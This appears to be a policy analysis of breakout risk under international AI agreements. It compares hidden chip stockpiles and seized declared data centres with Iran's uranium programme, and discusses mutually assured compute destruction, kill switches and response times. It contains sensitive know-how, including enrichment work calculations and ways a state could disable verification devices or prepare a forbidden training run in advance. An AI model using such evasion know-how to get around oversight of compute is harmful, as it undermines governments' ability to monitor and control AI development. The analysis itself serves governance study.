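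Code lasts as long as weights do, and a halt would help keep it useful because the chips it runs on would not change. Know-how is less durable because engineers forget, retire and move to other work. Iraq's nuclear programme lost much of its expertise this way after 1991. MIRI's plan would speed up this loss among law-abiding researchers by banning their work, while staff on a secret project could keep their skills by continuing to do research. But the project would have to recruit them from a small group. By MIRI's count, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical.

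### Research on sixteen chips

Limits on chips would do less to stop research than to stop large training runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Barnett used the papers that introduced the innovations to estimate how much computing the experiments took. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s. MIRI estimates from the same data that about two-thirds needed fewer than 16.

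By that measure, the registration rule alone would have blocked about a third of the 36 innovations. Some of the others needed hardware but hardly any training. A quarter of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

These figures probably understate how much hardware research requires. Barnett could count only published experiments, not the failures that came before them, and many papers did not test their method on a large model. He also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would learn to use them more carefully. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has been doubling every year. If that continues, the median will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, well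 above the registration limit.

That trend would make the rule more effective against small groups, but not against a state with a hidden cluster. Even the low end of MIRI's guess, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is ten times the projected median for 2028. The cluster would therefore be useful for developing better methods even if it was too small for the training run the state wanted.

For this reason, MIRI's agreement would also require governments to ban the most dangerous research, interview people who used to do it and place auditors in companies that might resume it. Registered clusters could use only approved methods in any run above 10^22 operations, so researchers could not secretly test a new method there on a large scale. The proposal still leaves open precisely how to define restricted research and how to check for it.

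These measures might slow progress without stopping it. MIRI's post includes a guess that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, methods would improve at about a third of their present rate. If a threefold gain in efficiency then took three years instead of one, methods would become 39 times as efficient in ten years. A hidden cluster that kept up this pace while losing 9 per cent of its chips each year could do 15 times as much after ten years as it could at the start.

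A secret project that began behind the best existing models might close the gap faster than that. MIRI argued in December 2025 that catch-up progress, in which developers reach a level others have already reached, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. Once the project had caught up, it would have nobody left to follow, and the ban on publishing research would deprive it of ideas that would be available to it under Plan A.

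Other governments would have trouble judging how far such a project had come, especially after a decade or more without AI research of their own. One suggestion is that international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a cheater has. They would need a good estimate of how many hidden chips still worked, and the shadow project could itself create the dangerous AI that the agreement is supposed to prevent. MIRI's post leaves open whether the idea is a good one.

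## Breakout with declared material: Iranian uranium and known data centres

A state whose hidden chips are ageing may do better to seize the chips it has declared. The declared chips are more numerous and often newer, and they already have power, cooling and staff. No state has yet done this under an AI agreement. The closest real case is Iran, because governments have tried for two decades to estimate how quickly it could turn its declared uranium into material for a bomb.

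### How to calculate breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium in the form of a gas. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and rate each centrifuge by how many units it can do in a year:

**breakout time = separative work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly work of each)**

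The work needed depends mainly on the starting material:

**separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

P, W and F are the masses of the product, the waste and the feed (the uranium that goes in), and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity takes 27.8 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The table shows how long 5,060 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, would take to make that much if each does about 0.9 units a year:

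| Starting material | Amount needed | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,100 kg | 5,400 units | 14 months |
| 5% enriched | 580 kg | 1,200 units | 3 months |
| 20% enriched | 130 kg | 430 units | 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 42 kg | 114 units | 9 days |

Most of the enrichment work comes early, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. By the time uranium reaches 60 per cent, the centrifuges have done about 98 per cent of the work. The times assume an ideal plant. Operators would lose some time rearranging their centrifuges for higher enrichment, and would still have to build the bomb.

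### The 2015 deal and its collapse

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on every part of this calculation in a deal with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. For ten years its main plant, Natanz, could run only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, about half as many as before. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also had to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

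The US government said that the deal would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to about a year, and the formula gives similar results. Before the deal, Iran had nearly 10,000 centrifuges running and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to make material for one bomb in about two months. The deal let it keep 203 kilograms of that uranium, which would supply a quarter of the material for a bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, which brings the total work to about 4,400 units, or just under a year for 5,060 centrifuges.

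The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another, mostly in full view of inspectors, and in 2021 it began enriching to 20 per cent and then to 60. This was the "creep out" that Samore describes. By May 2025 Fordow alone could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in days, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran had started Fordow in secret and put it under inspection only after its exposure in 2009, so this very short breakout time came from a declared plant.

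Inspectors could still measure Iran's uranium, but they lost track of its centrifuges after Iran ended their access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency cannot say how many centrifuges Iran now has.

### Losing track of the uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. That is enough for ten bombs at 42 kilograms each, and The Express Tribune (2026) gives the same number from IAEA calculations. Iran also had six tonnes enriched to as much as 5 per cent, which could supply up to ten more bombs, but each would take about ten times as much work.

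The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Much of the uranium probably survived. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and in early 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance in satellite images. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, and they still do not know exactly where it is (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

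Efforts to restore inspections have repeatedly failed. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, then agreed on new procedures with the IAEA in September. Later that month, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of earlier UN resolutions against Iran, as Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) records. Iran ended the new arrangement in November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. After the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war that June, the IAEA expected to return, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

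It had not done so by the time its board met on 19 November 2026. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. Iran said that month that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening to attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). There is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap to move towards a bomb (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*), but nobody outside Iran can show that it hasn't.

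Iran's case combines breakout with a durable stockpile. For years, its declared uranium shortened its breakout time. When inspectors lost track of that uranium, it became in effect a hidden stockpile, even though Iran had declared it. Uranium hardly decays, so Iran can wait. The bombing destroyed centrifuges, but they had already done 98 per cent of the work of enriching the uranium for a bomb. A small secret plant could do the rest. If each of Iran's newer IR-6 centrifuges does about five separative work units a year, 170 of them could make enough material for a bomb in seven weeks.

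### Breakout time for data centres

For a data centre, breakout time has two main parts:

**breakout time = preparation + training time**

Training time follows from the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, a state that seized its own declared chips would need:

| H100-equivalents seized | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations | 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
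| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1 million | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 5 million | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 20 million | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 14 days |

The bottom row is optimistic, because nobody has trained one model on 20 million chips, and the chips would be spread over many sites with slow connections between them. Even at 10 per cent utilisation, though, the 35-hour run would take only about six days.

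A state could shorten the run further by starting from a model it already has. A legal model just below an agreement's limit resembles uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because most of the work needed to reach the dangerous level has already been done. If a dangerous model took 10^27 operations to train and the state had a suitable legal one trained with 8 × 10^26, it might need only the last fifth of the run, provided that more training of the same kind would produce the dangerous ability.

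Preparation time is harder to estimate. The state has to send the inspectors away, disconnect their equipment, load its own software and test the cluster. It could ignore cameras and power meters, which only monitor the cluster. Devices that intercept data passing between chips, which Baker and colleagues describe, could take longer to remove if engineers had to rewire the network. Security features inside the chips might cause the longest delay if the chips could not run without another party's permission. But Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around both until researchers substantially improve them.

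The next table adds different preparation times to a run of 10^27 operations:

| H100-equivalents seized | 1 day to prepare | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 days | 36 days | 59 days | 119 days |
| 5 million | 7 days | 13 days | 36 days | 96 days |
| 20 million | 2 days | 8 days | 31 days | 91 days |

For the largest clusters, preparation takes up nearly all of the breakout time. Halving a stock of 20 million chips would add only 35 hours, whereas repairs and rewiring could add a month. An agreement would therefore slow breakout more by making the chips hard to restart than by modestly cutting their number.

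A cheater could do much of the preparation in advance by writing the code, choosing the data and practising on a small hidden cluster, where old chips would be good enough. This would speed up a breakout using seized declared chips, even if the hidden cluster were far too small to train the final model. Iran's centrifuges could similarly speed up a breakout using its declared uranium.

The 2015 deal's target of a one-year breakout time would be very hard to reach for AI. A state would need a full year to do 10^27 operations only if it had no more than about 79,000 H100-equivalents. With 20 million, it could do 2.5 × 10^29 operations in a year, 250 times as many. Better methods would also keep shortening the breakout time for AI, whereas physics fixes how much separative work a bomb requires.

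### More chips, and newer ones

Breakout deserves at least as much attention as hidden stockpiles, because the declared stock is much larger than any likely hidden one. In *AI 2040*, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and China might hide 500,000. A state that openly held a tenth of the world's total would have 20 million, or 40 times as many. If legal computing then doubled each year for five years while 5 per cent of the hidden chips failed annually, the declared stock would be about 1,650 times as large as the hidden one.

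The gap would be much narrower today. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total. If China hid all of these and declared the rest, its declared stock would be only about twice its hidden one. However, the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are.

Declared chips are also newer because their owners can keep buying them. If a country's computing power doubles every year, at least half of it is in chips less than a year old and at least three-quarters is in chips less than two years old. If it grows 2.5-fold every year, these shares rise to 60 and 84 per cent. A hidden stock that receives no new chips is at least five years old by the fifth year of an agreement.

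The 40-fold advantage already accounts for chip speed, because it is measured in H100-equivalents, but newer chips are also better in memory, electricity use and software. Under MIRI's proposed halt, the chips' age would matter much less, but the difference in numbers would remain.

### Known sites and idle chips

Both *AI 2040* and MIRI's proposal would put nearly all chips in known data centres. About 99 per cent of AI computing power is already in large sites that owners could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

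Chips are much harder to remove than uranium. Iran's entire stock of 60 per cent uranium weighed less than half a tonne, without its containers. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, before counting network and cooling equipment. A government would lose track of that much hardware only if its monitoring were very poor, so it would also know where to strike if it decided to destroy the chips.

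Concentrating chips in large data centres makes a breakout easier to see but quicker to carry out, because the cheater already has a finished cluster. If the same chips were spread over thousands of small sites, the state would have to move or connect them before it could use them for one large run, and others might notice. An agreement could slow a breakout by capping the size of each site and the speed of the links between sites, though developers are already learning to train models over several locations.

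Keeping chips switched off would add the time needed to restart them and make a violation easier to detect, because a data centre that should be idle would start drawing power and giving off heat. Inspectors could also keep essential parts, such as network switches or power supplies, in another country, so that a state would have to replace thousands of them before it could train anything. Under the 2015 deal, Iran similarly put its surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring and shipped most of its low-enriched uranium abroad.

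But owners who left 20 million H100s idle would give up as much as about $370 billion a year in rent, at the late-2025 price of $2.10 an hour per chip. The price would fall if so many chips came onto the market, but the loss would still be very large. MIRI's agreement would let people go on using existing models, so many chips would have to stay on. *AI 2040* depends on growth in legal computing to make the agreement attractive, so even fewer chips could sit idle under its plan.

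### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes to deter breakout by making each side's data centres easy for the other to destroy, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do it. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the two could build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either country could then destroy its rival's data centres without killing anyone or attacking the rival's territory.

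The purpose is to make progress reversible, so that if the agreement collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had added under it and return roughly to where they began. After five doublings, chips from before the agreement would make up only 3 per cent of the total, so a state that broke out would expect to lose nearly everything it had gained. This strongly deters a state from trying to outgrow a rival.

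Destroying a state's newer chips does less to stop it if it wants only a single model of a known kind. If a country began with 20 million H100-equivalents at home, it would still have most of them after its newer chips were gone. By the formula, they could complete 10^27 operations in about two days. The country would also keep every training method published since the start, which would make its old chips more useful than before. This kind of breakout would therefore remain possible unless the agreement also covered the old chips.

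Friedman raises other objections in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and would bargain over access and security guarantees. He also doubts that vulnerable data centres would make relations more stable, because in a crisis each government might fear that the other would attack first, destroy its chips and then race ahead. Governments could also use a kill switch to apply pressure in a dispute over trade or territory.

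Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says that either country could destroy the other's compute only if it was willing to lose its own, and that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. These problems matter most when a violation is ambiguous. If inspectors found 2 per cent of a site's chip-hours unexplained, few presidents would want to wreck their own AI industry in response. A cheater could exploit this reluctance by breaking the agreement in small steps, as Iran did after 2019. An agreement would also need milder penalties, such as temporarily shutting down one site.

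*What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the threat makes cheating unprofitable and calls it the plan's most elegant idea. But it notes that in the plan's own examples of failure, the monitoring usually works and the people in charge explain the warning away. In one, a leader decides to scale up and dares the world to stop him. Iran's case makes this fear credible. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) complains that the IAEA's board had spent over a year giving Iran more time without getting better cooperation.

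### Threats of sabotage

Even without an agreement, rivals could threaten each other's data centres. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that a state that bid aggressively to dominate AI would face sabotage before it succeeded. Rivals might begin by secretly degrading its training runs and go as far as missile strikes on its data centres. They thought this already described relations between the leading AI powers.

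Data centres seem easy to damage. A 2025 report described in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that relatively cheap attacks could disable them for months. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them tempting targets for countries such as China and Russia, and urges Western governments to protect them better. But stronger security would also make sabotage a less reliable deterrent. Governments want strong protection against model theft, and the same protection would help a state planning to break out resist attempts to stop it.

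Threats and inspections can also work against each other. Stephen N R reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister suggested requests to visit the bombed sites might be a way to find out how well American weapons had worked. An attacker could likewise use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. A state that expected an attack would have a reason to keep some chips off the list, so a threat meant to prevent breakout could encourage hoarding.

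### Responding before the run ends

Other governments can stop a breakout only if they act before training finishes:

**response time = detection + decision + action**

Detection should be the fastest part, because other governments would notice within hours if a state expelled inspectors or cut off their cameras. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Governments would then not need to prove what the chips were doing. The exception is a forbidden run disguised as an approved one, which could be well under way before anyone objected.

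Decisions are likely to take longer. If detection took one day, the decision two weeks and the attack another day, a response would take 16 days. Including a week's preparation, one million chips would need 36 days to perform 10^27 operations, so the response would come in time to stop them, but it would be too late to stop 20 million chips, which would need eight days.

Governments can act much faster when they have planned ahead. The IAEA's board declared Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had prepared for years and did not wait for the board to agree on a response. The bombing campaign lasted 12 days, longer than the fastest training runs in the table.

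Kill switches could shorten the response to minutes, especially if they worked automatically, but this would make false alarms dangerous. If an agreement covered 100 sites and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every year, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in any year. An automatic system would be safer if it only paused a site and let people decide whether to destroy it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into verification devices. That would protect against abuse but add delay, and the rule would fail completely if the cheater could veto the decision.

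After training ends, destroying the data centre achieves less, because the cheater can quickly copy the model's weights to another site. The cheater would still need chips to run the model, and an old hidden stock could be most useful for this. A few thousand H100s could run many copies of a model that only millions of newer chips could have trained in time.
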